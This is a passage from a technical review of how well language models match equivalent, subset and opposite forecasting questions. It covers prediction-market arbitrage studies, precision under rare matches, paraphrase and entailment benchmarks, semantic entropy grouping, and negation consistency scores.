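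The researchers looked for pairs of markets in which some set of outcomes in one had to come true exactly when some set in the other did, so that the two sets had the same combined YES-region. Their summary, *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, gives an example in which a Democratic win costs $0.48 in the market on the winner, and all the Republican margins together cost $0.40 in the market on the margin. Buying all of them costs $0.88 and pays $1 whoever wins. According to the summary, the study left out one-directional dependencies.

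A rejected pair can therefore be closely related. The most common rejects included pairs such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the whole election. Another 28 pairs resembled "Will a Democrat win Montana Presidential Election?" and "Kamala flips a 2020 Trump state?". Saguillo and colleagues rejected these because a winning Democrat need not have been Harris. Even if it had to be Harris, the first outcome would only be a subset of the second, since she could have flipped a different state. Gebele and Matthes were looking for subsets and might well have counted such a pair as a success.

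Other rejected pairs were errors by the model. It confused the popular vote with the electoral college, and Senate elections with House elections. In one case, it linked New York's Senate race to the race for the state's 19th congressional district. The paper doesn't report how many of the 361 rejected pairs were confusions of this kind and how many were real but weaker relations, so readers can't calculate the model's error rate on equivalence or subset judgments.

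Ambiguous questions caused a separate problem. Eight markets accounted for 1,469 pairs that the paper calls invalid. One asked who would be the next major candidate to drop out of the Republican race, but the questions given to the model didn't make clear that only one answer could count. Another divided the result in Iowa into ranges that met at 4%, so a margin of exactly 4% fitted two ranges. Most of the 1,469 pairs were probably among the outputs that failed the consistency checks, in which case these eight badly worded markets caused about a third of the failures. The invalid pairs can't all have been among the dependent pairs, because all eight markets had several outcomes and only 1,447 of the dependent pairs included such a market.

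This may have led to a missed match. Several of the 13 accepted pairs link the winner of a state to the winning margin there, for example in Georgia, Arizona and Nevada, but none does so for Iowa. If Polymarket also had a market on who would win Iowa, it should have been paired with the market on the Iowa margin. Nobody reviewed the 40,057 pairs that the model labeled independent, or the 4,727 without a usable answer, so the total number of missed matches is unknown.

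Manual review wasn't perfect either. One of the 13 accepted pairs links the market on which party would win New York to the question "Will New York move right in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election?". A Republican win would have been a move to the right, but so would a narrower Democratic win, which is what happened. Harris won the state by about 13 points, compared with about 23 for Biden in 2020. Unless the criteria defined "move right" unusually, this pair is only a subset, and the correct count is 12.

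The breakdown by market type also contains a mistake. The preprint reports that 94 pairs of single-question markets and four pairs of multi-outcome markets passed the logical check, and that manual review then accepted 11 of the multi-outcome pairs, which is more than had passed. The version published at AFT 2025 has the same figures. The labels "single-question" and "multi-outcome" may have been swapped, which would explain the contradiction, but this is a guess. The totals add up, and an appendix lists all 13 accepted pairs, so the mistake doesn't affect the overall result.

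### Why rare matches make precision hard

The false-positive rate usually means the share of non-matching pairs that a system wrongly accepts. A low rate doesn't guarantee high precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct.

Suppose a system judges 10,000 pairs of questions, of which 100 (1%) are true matches. With a recall of 99%, it finds 99 of them. If it also accepts 2% of the other 9,900 pairs, that adds 198 false matches, so only a third of the 297 pairs it accepts are true matches.

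In general, if π is the share of pairs that truly match, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table uses the same recall of 99% and false-positive rate of 2% throughout. Only the share of true matches changes.

| True matches among 10,000 pairs | Found | False matches accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,950 | 100 | 98% |
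| 1,000 (10%) | 990 | 180 | 85% |
| 100 (1%) | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |

A test set with equal numbers of matches and non-matches would thus make the system look excellent, even though it would be nearly useless on pairs where only one in a thousand is a match. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because in the example with 100 matches the system is right on 98% of pairs, while one that rejected every pair would be right on 99%. To reach 95% precision in that example, the system could accept only about five of the 9,900 non-matches.

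Filters and retrieval help partly because they raise the share of true matches before the model decides. The non-matches that remain are harder to identify because their texts are the most similar, so a false-positive rate measured on random pairs will usually be lower than the rate on retrieved pairs.

### Which denominator does the 2% use?

By the strict standard of Saguillo and colleagues, 46,347 of their 46,360 pairs were not matches, assuming the model missed none. The automated steps passed 361 of these to the reviewers, a false-positive rate of 0.8%, which is lower than the 2% ceiling that Gebele and Matthes report. But about 97% of the pairs the reviewers received were not matches, because only about one in 3,600 of all the pairs was a true match.

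Gebele and Matthes say that verification "reduces the false-positive rate to below 2%", but they don't give the counts behind this figure. It can't be a rate of about 2% over all the retrieved pairs. Their retrieval step produced about 2 million pairs, or about 1 million if every pair turned up twice, once from each side. Even 2% of 1 million would be 20,000 false matches, which is more than the 13,130 relations they found in total.

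The 2% figure may mean that fewer than 2% of the accepted relations were wrong, which would be a very good result, with at most about 260 errors among the 13,130. Or it may mean that fewer than 2% of the non-matches that reached the validation step were wrongly accepted. In that case, precision depends on how many non-matches there were, which the paper doesn't report. If 10,000 reached validation, up to 200 of the accepted relations could be false matches, but if 200,000 did, up to 4,000 could be, or about 30% of the total.

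The first human sample doesn't settle this. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. A perfect result on 1,000 random pairs would therefore still allow a false-positive rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 to 6,000 false matches among 1 to 2 million retrieved pairs. Such a sample would also contain only about 6 to 13 of the relations that the pipeline found. The actual sample was stratified, with set numbers of pairs drawn from different groups, but the paper doesn't identify the groups. Labelling a sample of 1,000 accepted relations would have measured precision directly.

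False matches would also affect the study's economic findings. Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of matched markets typically stayed 2–4% away from the levels arbitrage should produce, even when trading was heavy. They attribute this mainly to the need to tie up money on both platforms until the question resolves. That is plausible, but two markets on slightly different questions would also have lasting price differences, because they aren't worth the same.

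The risk from false matches is greatest in the simulation of a trader who always chose the matched pair with the highest available yield. This strategy made 15 trades and returned 1,219% over 800 days. Choosing the highest yield also tends to select false matches, because a large price gap is more likely between different questions than between equivalent ones. Even if only 2% of all the relations were wrong, the share among those 15 trades could be much higher.

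### What else differed between the studies

Matches were also far more common in the first study because it compared different platforms. Polymarket and Kalshi both want a market on each big election, so we should expect equivalent questions. Polymarket controls which markets it creates and has little reason to list the same question twice. Saguillo and colleagues also didn't use embeddings to select similar pairs within the election group, so their model judged all 46,360 pairs, including a great many that shared only a date.

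The texts and models differed too. Gebele and Matthes gave descriptions and some resolution details to their model, while the DeepSeek model had only the questions. Gebele and Matthes don't name the model they used for verification, so their result is hard to reproduce or compare with later ones. The DeepSeek model is far behind the strongest models of December 2026, and some of its failures look typical of its generation, such as getting stuck in a loop and listing every possible combination of answers. A current model would probably do that much less often and be less likely to confuse the Senate with the House. It would still have trouble with the eight ambiguous markets if it received only the questions.

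Neither study reports how often a model correctly judges whether two markets are equivalent. The first reports high agreement between a model and one person, on a sample of unknown composition. The second reports that few of a weaker model's suggestions met a demanding standard, which even a correct judgment of "subset" would have failed.

### Tests that use outcomes, and a stricter design

Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025), in *Semantic Trading*, tried a method that needs no human labels. They used 778 resolved Polymarket markets, most of which had questions naming a month between April and July 2025. They grouped the markets by embedding, then had a language model pick out pairs whose outcomes were very likely to be related and predict whether each pair would resolve the same way or differently. They compared these predictions with how the markets resolved, over 30 runs for each month.

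| Month (2025) | Mean share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| April | 62.0% |
| May | 60.7% |
| June | 72.6% |
| July | 50.9% |

These figures are much lower than any in the study across ten platforms, but they measure something else, because the prompt didn't ask for equivalent questions. One of the paper's examples pairs a US tariff on alcohol from the EU with EU tariffs on the US, on the grounds that the EU would probably retaliate, which is a forecast about trade policy rather than a judgment about meaning. Another pairs an increase in tariffs on Canada with their removal and predicts different outcomes, although both questions resolve NO if the tariffs stay the same.

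A score based on outcomes can also be too high. At the rates Bosse and colleagues found, unrelated questions would be expected to agree 58% of the time, which is close to the results for April and May. Capponi and colleagues say their results for April to June are well above chance, but they don't report how often a system that always answered "same" would have been right on these pairs. They also note that many of the linked markets seem to be similar questions with different cutoff dates. A model that mistook a June deadline for a July one would still get credit whenever both questions had the same answer.

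In the graph of one group of tariff markets, the model's predictions rarely contradicted each other. For example, it rarely linked A to B and B to C while treating A and C as opposites. But even in the best month, more than a quarter of its predictions were wrong on average, so predictions can be consistent and still be wrong.

*Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) proposes a way to compare how Polymarket and Kalshi settle their markets. It treats identical outcomes as "necessary but not sufficient" for a match. To match fully, two contracts must have the same proposition and polarity, threshold and rounding, and cutoff and time zone, and use the same source or sources documented as equivalent. They must also handle revised data and cancellations the same way and pay out the same in every state considered. Pairs with one documented difference go into a separate tier. Researchers can use these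 pairs to see how much the difference matters but can't pool them with the full matches.

Two reviewers would independently judge each possible full match from archived copies of the rules. The published results would include their agreement on each field, and their first verdicts would stay on record even after they settled a disagreement. The proposal also includes separate counts of the candidates, the accepted matches and the pairs used in the final analysis, which are needed to interpret a figure like the 2%. As a control, it includes false pairs that share only a title or an outcome. *Two Models of Event Finality* reports no matched pairs, so this design has not yet produced accuracy figures.

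## Do models recognise the same question in different words?

The market studies do not establish how often models judge equivalence correctly, but researchers have measured how well models make similar judgements on shorter texts. In natural language inference (NLI), a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase detection, the judge decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Both tasks have large sets of human-labelled pairs.

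A model can score well on such a set for the wrong reasons, so researchers also test whether its verdicts are robust. A robust model gives the same verdict when someone rewords one of the texts, swaps their order or rephrases the instructions, and changes its verdict when the meaning changes. The last condition is needed because a model that called every pair a match would meet all the others.

### Quora, PAWS and HANS

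Quora, a question-and-answer site, wants a single page for each distinct question. In 2017 it released more than 400,000 pairs of questions, labelled as duplicates if both had the same intent. Its first sample contained far too many duplicates, so it added pairs of related but different questions. About 37% of the final pairs were duplicates, but because Quora adjusted the mix, this figure doesn't show how often duplicates occur on the site.

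Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) tested 15 models on these pairs in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*. The best got 83.4% right, compared with 63.1% for always answering "not a duplicate". It added up numerical representations of the words in each question, so it had no information about word order and would have represented "Will Spain beat France?" and "Will France beat Spain?" identically. It still beat more complex models that processed the words in sequence. A high score on the Quora pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell apart questions that differ only in word order.

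Some of the labels are also wrong. Sharma and colleagues found "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" labelled as different questions, and "What programming languages do what?" and "What do all programming languages do?" labelled as duplicates. They didn't estimate how common these mistakes are, so we can't tell from their work what score a perfect judge would get.

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset published in 2019, consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Only some of the pairs are paraphrases. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) tests models on the English part of a later version with the question "Do both sentences mean the same thing?" That question is about as vague as FutureSearch's instruction for removing duplicates.

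HANS, also from 2019, covers the same weakness in entailment. As *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains, its pairs target three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a sentence entails | Example where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The minister was criticised by the bank" / "The minister criticised the bank" |
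| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The bank near the ministry closed" / "The ministry closed" |
| Constituent | Any complete clause within it | "If the bank cuts its rate, shares will rise" / "The bank cuts its rate" |

*UNMASK* (2026) reports results for BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. After training on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, it scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 52.4% on HANS, which has just two possible answers. On the HANS pairs that share words but lack entailment, it scored about 10%, so it treated shared words as entailment about nine times in ten. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025, did no better on HANS as a whole, scoring 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Few people would choose either model to match forecasting questions, and these scores don't show how well the strongest models of December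 2026 would do. But small entailment models are still common in systems that compare large numbers of texts.

### Rewording the texts and the instructions

Rewording a question often changes how well a model answers it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, and most were less accurate on the paraphrases than on the originals. Some of the models may have seen the original questions in training. The paper also tested how models answer questions, not whether they can match them, and a model that answers two versions differently might still recognise them as the same question if shown both together.

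Direct comparisons between models give mixed results. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared Qwen3 4B with the much larger Qwen3 235B as judges of whether an answer matched a reference answer. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, and the smaller model's errors were mostly missed matches, where it rejected less obvious rewordings. But in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether outputs from a dialogue had the same content, and their kappa was only 0.38. Gebele and Matthes reported 0.94 for market pairs. The studies used different material and models, so the gap mainly shows that an agreement figure from one study can't be generalised to all equivalence judgments.

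The wording of the instructions also affects verdicts, even those of recent models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested models as true-or-false judges with a base prompt, a short one and a long one. The last two columns show how many verdicts differed from those given under the base prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | Changed, short | Changed, long |
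|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 93.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.6% | 94.0% | 83.5% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, which FutureSearch used to remove duplicates, was only about one point more accurate with the short prompt, but its verdict changed on 19 of about 248 items (a total inferred from the error counts). Eleven of the changes corrected a mistake and eight introduced one. GPT-5.6 Terra made one error with the base prompt and 41 with the long one, all of them wrong rejections. A judge that behaved like this on forecasting questions would miss many matches, and more detailed instructions would make it miss more.

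Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) repeated identical calls to eight open models, using settings meant to remove randomness, and the answer changed in 7.7% of 9,600 combinations of model and question. The study used different models and ordinary test questions, but its figure is as large as the changes for Haiku. A test of prompt wording should therefore also repeat the same prompt, to measure how many verdicts change without any rewording.

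Judges also have to detect changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that made a claim broader or more definite. The judges were best at detecting stronger quantifiers, such as "all" in place of "some", and extensions to a new domain, with a detection score of 0.445. They were worst at detecting removed hedges, with a score of 0.210. Replacing "may" with "will" in "the bank may cut its rate", for example, makes the claim much more definite.

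### Grouping answers by two-way entailment

The best-documented use of equivalence judgments is in semantic entropy, a method for detecting when a chatbot is making up an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. The idea is that a model that is guessing will give answers with different meanings when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the version that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, which groups the answers as follows:

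1. Sample several answers to one question, and put the first in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with one representative of each existing group. An NLI model or a general language model judges whether the answer entails the representative and whether the representative entails the answer.
3. If both hold, add the answer to that group. If no group fits, start a new one.
4. Repeat until every answer has a group, then calculate the entropy.

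In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers the question "When did the bank first cut its rate?" five times. Three answers are rewordings of "on 12 June", one is "in June" and one is "in July". "On 12 June" entails "in June", but not the reverse, so the correct groups have three, one and one members, and the entropy is 0.95. If the judge checks only the first direction, "in June" joins the 12 June group and the entropy falls to 0.50, which makes the model look more certain than it is. If the judge recognises none of the rewordings, there are five groups and the entropy rises to 1.61, which makes the model look less certain than it is.

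The judge's instructions can undo the strictness of the two-way check. *VISTA* (2026) prompts its judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to ignore "wording or detail level" and compare only core claims. Under that rule, "in June" might well match "on 12 June". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) has a better prompt for forecasting questions because it rules out a match if the paraphrase adds or removes a constraint. The software that parses the judge's replies can also introduce errors. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts any reply containing the word "entailment" as a yes, so "no entailment" would also count.

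### How often is the grouping wrong?

Chejarla checked this grouping on short answers to trivia questions. A small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-small, compared 297,463 pairs of answers and merged 9,812. In a random sample of 200 merged pairs, Chejarla rated 175 acceptable, nine debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits.

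Wrong merges made up 8% of the accepted matches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. They would be only about 0.3% of all non-matching pairs, assuming that the model missed few matches. A single rater checked the sample. It contained no rejected pairs, so the rate of missed matches is unknown. Chejarla thinks a larger NLI model would avoid most of the wrong merges.

Grouping answers by entailment didn't help detect wrong answers, which was its purpose. Every method that relied on agreement between answers did slightly worse with this grouping than when it just compared the text, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. That may be because trivia answers are short and often identical. Forecasting questions from different platforms almost never have identical text.

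In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) looked for pairs that the usual ways of comparing answers would get wrong, and used 1,000 pairs in each test.

| Method | Pairs | Mean similarity | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Correct answers of very different lengths | 0.29 | High |
| NLI model | A correct sentence and the bare answer | 0.27 | High |
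| Text embeddings | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | 0.91 | Low |
| A language model's internal representations | Contradictory sentences with the same ending | 0.87 | Low |

The NLI models tended to treat "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" as different, while embeddings barely distinguished Paris from Madrid. These results are averages, not error rates, and unrelated texts might also score fairly high with some embeddings. Still, the results support using embeddings only to find candidate matches, as FutureSearch does, and leaving the decision to another judge.

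Hoche and colleagues also trained an encoder that reads each answer together with the question. For training, they labelled all correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. When they built this encoder into existing methods for detecting unreliable answers, results improved in 120 of 126 settings. This labelling works because each question has one right answer. It wouldn't work for resolved forecasting questions, because two questions that both resolved YES can be unrelated.

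Entailment models did better in other tests. According to *SePer* (2025), an entailment model matched human equivalence labels much better than word matching did, and almost as well as GPT-4. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups made by a language model, an entailment model and embeddings with groups made by a person. All three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on every measure, and none was consistently best. Hoche and colleagues picked pairs that differ a lot in length, so their results show where entailment models fail but not how often they fail on typical answers.

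Judges also make more errors on some pairs than on others. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) finds, in a mathematical analysis, that when a judge confuses some pairs of meanings more than others, this changes how quickly the entropy estimate improves as the number of answers grows, even if the error probabilities are known. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) reaches a similar result for judges that recognise some meanings less reliably than others. One average error rate is therefore not enough to correct for a judge's mistakes.

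### Symmetry and transitivity

If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. A two-way entailment check has this symmetry by design, because it makes the same two comparisons whichever text comes first. If a model is instead asked in a single prompt whether two texts are equivalent, its answer may depend on their order.

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested such a prompt on 1,725 sentence pairs from MRPC, a Microsoft collection of human-labelled paraphrases. Swapping the sentences lowered GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.74 to 0.72 and left GPT-4o mini's at 0.67. With a few worked examples in the prompt, swapping changed GPT-4o's score from 0.77 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.65 to 0.66. These differences are small, though Guan and colleagues call the sensitivity meaningful.

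The scores don't measure how many verdicts changed, though. GPT-4o mini may have given the same verdicts both times, or it may have changed many of them in ways that cancelled out, as mostly happened with Haiku and the short prompt. The right measure of symmetry is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after the swap, which the paper doesn't report.

Both models' F1 scores are surprisingly low. About two-thirds of the MRPC test pairs are labelled equivalent, so a judge that always answered "equivalent" would score about 0.80, higher than either model. The models missed many pairs that the annotators had labelled equivalent, with a recall of 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-4o mini without examples. Perhaps their standard of equivalence was stricter than the annotators', which would be better for forecasting questions.

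Most published tests of transitivity concern quality rankings. The closest to a test of equivalence is a measure in *TrustJudge* (2025), which counts cases where a judge calls A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but not A and C. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, judge eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Overall, 0.8% to 4.1% of the results broke transitivity, but for one model and criterion, two-thirds of the documents had at least one violation. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so a 2% violation rate spread at random would also affect about two-thirds of the documents. That figure alone therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the problems are concentrated in certain documents.

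As with the Sakura Sushi records, missing details can break transitivity even if every verdict is reasonable. Chejarla's rule for comparing dates treats a missing month or day as compatible with anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. The groups then depend on which dates come first. If "2000" comes first, it represents the group and both full dates join it. If the full dates come first, they form two groups and "2000" joins one of them. So if some questions in a set lack a deadline, processing the same set in a different order could delete different questions.

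### Rewriting questions into a standard form

Instead of comparing differently worded questions, a system could rewrite each one into a standard form. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether paraphrasing a question changes a model's forecast. They had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each of 104 forecasting questions and removed the invalid paraphrases by hand. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probabilities and counted a strong violation if any two versions of a question got forecasts more than 20 percentage points apart.

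| Model | Strong violations, ordinary prompt | Strong violations, standard-form prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 | 12.5% | 14.4% |

The standard-form prompt, which told the model to write a canonical paraphrase of the question and answer that instead, brought no clear gain. GPT-4's increase was two questions out of 104, which may be chance, while GPT-3.5-turbo's was seven. Fluri and colleagues say that the models didn't always produce the same paraphrase and that the added instructions probably confused them, but suspect that a better prompt exists. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the original violations, judging by a test that repeated exactly the same question four times.

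The experiment tested forecasts from two 2023 models, not equivalence judgments, but a matcher that relied on standard forms would face the same difficulty. If the model rewrites one version of a question as "cut its policy rate" and another as "ease monetary policy", the forms still differ, and another judge has to compare them.

Later work has mostly used other methods. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to answer paraphrased questions consistently, and reports that small models became about as consistent as much larger ones. The structured question entries in Prometheus are also a kind of standard form. Their fixed fields leave a model fewer ways to express the same thing than a free rewrite does.

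### From single sentences to resolution criteria

None of these tests used pairs of forecasting questions with full resolution criteria, which can run to several paragraphs. Length may make the task harder. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on entailment when sentences were longer and shared fewer words. Guan and colleagues saw larger order effects with longer inputs. For example, when GPT-4o had to predict which of two long answers people would prefer, swapping the answers lowered its F1 from 0.53 to 0.50. But that task is harder in other ways too, so length may not be the reason.

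Fluri and colleagues also tested rewording within longer documents. They trained a small legal language model to predict whether the facts of a case amounted to a human rights violation, then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases without changing its meaning. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions flipped. A test that rewords random sentences in resolution criteria could make a judge look more robust than it is.

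Long criteria also require more comparisons. If a judge compares each clause correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it compares all ten clauses of a matching pair correctly only 82% of the time, and any one error could make it miss the match. When two questions differ in just one of the ten clauses, the judge only has to notice that difference, but the nine matching clauses make the questions look the same.

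Full criteria can also make the judgment easier, because they define terms that a title leaves open. "Ease monetary policy" could mean several things unless the criteria count only a cut in the policy rate. Scores on single sentences therefore can't be converted into an error rate for full questions, which could be higher or lower. They are most informative about systems that compare only titles or short descriptions, as many do in their first steps.

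## Can models tell a question from its opposite?

Two questions can be opposites even if they differ by only one word, and they can be equivalent even if they share few words. The table shows the cosine similarity of the question "Will the central bank cut its policy rate by 30 June?" to an opposite and to a paraphrase. For this calculation, each question is a list with a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every other word.

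| Second question | Relation | Words shared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank not cut its policy rate by 30 June? | Opposite | 11 | 0.96 |
| Will the bank lower its benchmark interest rate on or before 30 June? | Equivalent | 7 | 0.59 |

A judge that relied on shared words would match a question with its opposite and miss a paraphrase that used different words. Modern embeddings are better at recognising paraphrases because they place words like "cut" and "lower" close together. They help less with opposites, because a question and its negation have the same subject, so their embeddings tend to point in similar directions. Nothing makes opposite meanings point in opposite directions. An embedding search will therefore often return opposites as possible matches, and the model that makes the final decision has to tell them apart.

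A model can't identify opposites just by looking for the word "not". The opposite of "Will the bank cut its policy rate by 30 June?" can be written as "Will the bank get through 30 June without cutting its policy rate?", which doesn't contain the word. "Will the bank announce that it will not cut its policy rate by 30 June?" does contain it but isn't an opposite, because the bank could leave the rate alone without announcing anything, or make the announcement and then cut anyway. If a system copies answers between questions, mistaking a question for its opposite reverses the answer. A 90% forecast on a question that resolved YES would then get a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01, where lower is better.

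### Opposites and rivals

Rival questions compete, but unlike exact opposites, they can both resolve NO. "Will the Democrats win?" and "Will the Republicans win?" are rivals rather than opposites if an independent can win. The same is true of questions about whether each team will win a football match that can end in a draw.

Small changes in wording can determine whether two questions are exact opposites or only mutually exclusive. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who answers 50% to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 70% to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?" These answers are inconsistent because the two outcomes can't both happen, yet their probabilities add up to more than 100%. But strictly, the questions aren't exact opposites, since both resolve NO if nobody is elected. Another question in the paper depends on the Democratic Party "failing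 to gain a majority" in the House. That is the exact opposite of gaining one, because it also covers a House in which no party has a majority.

An exact opposite must also reverse the resolution criteria, including their default rules. One of the paper's example questions is whether Russia will launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030, and it resolves NO if the facts are unclear. Its exact opposite would have to resolve YES in that case. If a model negates the event but keeps the default rule, both questions resolve NO when the facts are unclear.

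Annulment can also keep a question and its opposite from resolving in opposite ways. If a resolver annuls one question because its named source has closed, and the other question uses a different source, only one of them gets an answer. Even if the resolver always annuls both together, the probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of annulment at 8%, the historical rate at Metaculus, and considers YES and NO equally likely otherwise. The forecaster could reasonably give YES a probability of 46% on both questions, or 50% if they exclude annulled cases. Excluding them makes more sense on a platform that doesn't score annulled questions. Paleka and colleagues allow a third resolution, "None", only for conditional questions, so their negation check assumes that one of the two questions will resolve YES.

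### Generating opposites and scoring the forecasts

In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues published the best-documented system for generating opposite questions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, writes a negated version and a reworded version of each question, including the resolution criteria. Another GPT-4o call rejects a pair if the second set of criteria doesn't negate the first. The system then asks a forecaster each question separately and scores the two answers for consistency.

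If a is the forecast for a question and b is the forecast for its opposite, the violation score is:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The score, V, is 0 if a and b sum to 1. It is the profit, in dollars, that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The trader deals with an automated market maker whose starting prices are the forecasts a and b. For moving a price, the trader earns the change in the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual result. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same whichever question resolves YES.

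A pair of forecasts fails the check if V is at least 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the Republicans and Democrats a total of 110%. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, V is 0.01015. The earlier measure by Fluri and colleagues depended only on how far the sum was from 100%, so it gave 50% and 60% the same score as 89% and 1%. V is 0.057 for 89% and 1%, because it penalises errors more heavily when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

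### How a coherent forecaster can fail

The example with the two parties works because a total above 100% is impossible for rivals as well as for opposites. A total below 100% is a contradiction only if the questions are exact opposites, and the formula doesn't make that distinction. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate a 50% chance, a rival 40% and a third candidate the remaining 10%. If the questions about the first two candidates pass as opposites, the score is:

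V = −2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.6) + √(0.5 × 0.4)) = −2 ln(0.994936) ≈ 0.01015

The forecaster fails, even though the three probabilities are coherent. The trader's profit isn't guaranteed either. The trader would move the two prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, and would gain about 1 cent if either of the first two candidates won but lose about 19 cents if the third did.

The table applies the formula to other coherent forecasts that don't sum to 100%.

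| Situation | Forecasts | Left over | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two close rivals and a third candidate | 50%, 40% | 10% | 0.010 | Fails |
| A strong favourite, a weak rival and a third candidate | 89%, 1% | 10% | 0.057 | Fails |
| Two football teams that may draw | 45%, 30% | 25% | 0.066 | Fails |
| A strong favourite, a weak rival and a third candidate | 90%, 5% | 5% | 0.009 | Passes |
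| Exact opposites with a chance of annulment | 46%, 46% | 8% | 0.006 | Passes |

In the football case, a perfectly coherent forecaster gets almost the same score as o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which averaged 0.07 on one set of questions and 0.08 on another. Paleka and colleagues also use a second measure, which allows for the noise in a forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulated outcomes. This measure has the same problem, since the forecasts of 50% and 40% score 0.143, above the limit of 0.129.

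### How many generated pairs are wrong?

Paleka and colleagues don't give an error rate for their generated pairs. Their figure of "less than 5%" refers to the answers that an online model found for the underlying questions. They warn that writing detailed criteria that match a combination of questions isn't straightforward, and that only the newest models of the time could do it. Negating one question is easier than combining two, but default rules and third outcomes can still cause mistakes.

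The checking step might miss some of these mistakes, because GPT-4o both writes and checks the pairs. If it overlooks the possibility of a draw when writing an opposite, it may well overlook it again when checking. The instructions may also not be strict enough. The prompt for a related check, on whether one statement implies another, includes a worked example in which the correct answer is that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, but an isolated office network can have its own email.

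A flaw in the original question can also make its opposite wrong. One example in the paper is a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline in its title is "before 2030", but its criteria count landings up to 31 December 2030. If a model used only the title to write the opposite, it might ask whether SpaceX will fail to land anyone before 2030. Both questions would then resolve YES if SpaceX first landed people in mid-2030. The example shows why a checker needs to read the criteria, although it only illustrates the data format and resolves too late to have been in the main tests.

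Fluri and colleagues designed consistency checks so that people could verify the relation between the questions. If the relation holds, every violation proves that at least one forecast is wrong. When a model verifies the relation instead, a violation may mean only that the model misjudged the relation.

The quality of the pairs matters more as forecasters improve. Suppose 5% of the pairs are really rivals and every forecaster fails on all of them. A forecaster with a measured failure rate of 58% would then have a rate of about 56% on the sound pairs, which is only slightly lower. But a much better forecaster that failed on only 2% of the sound pairs would have a measured rate of about 7%, and bad pairs would cause more than two-thirds of its failures.

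### How often did the forecasters fail?

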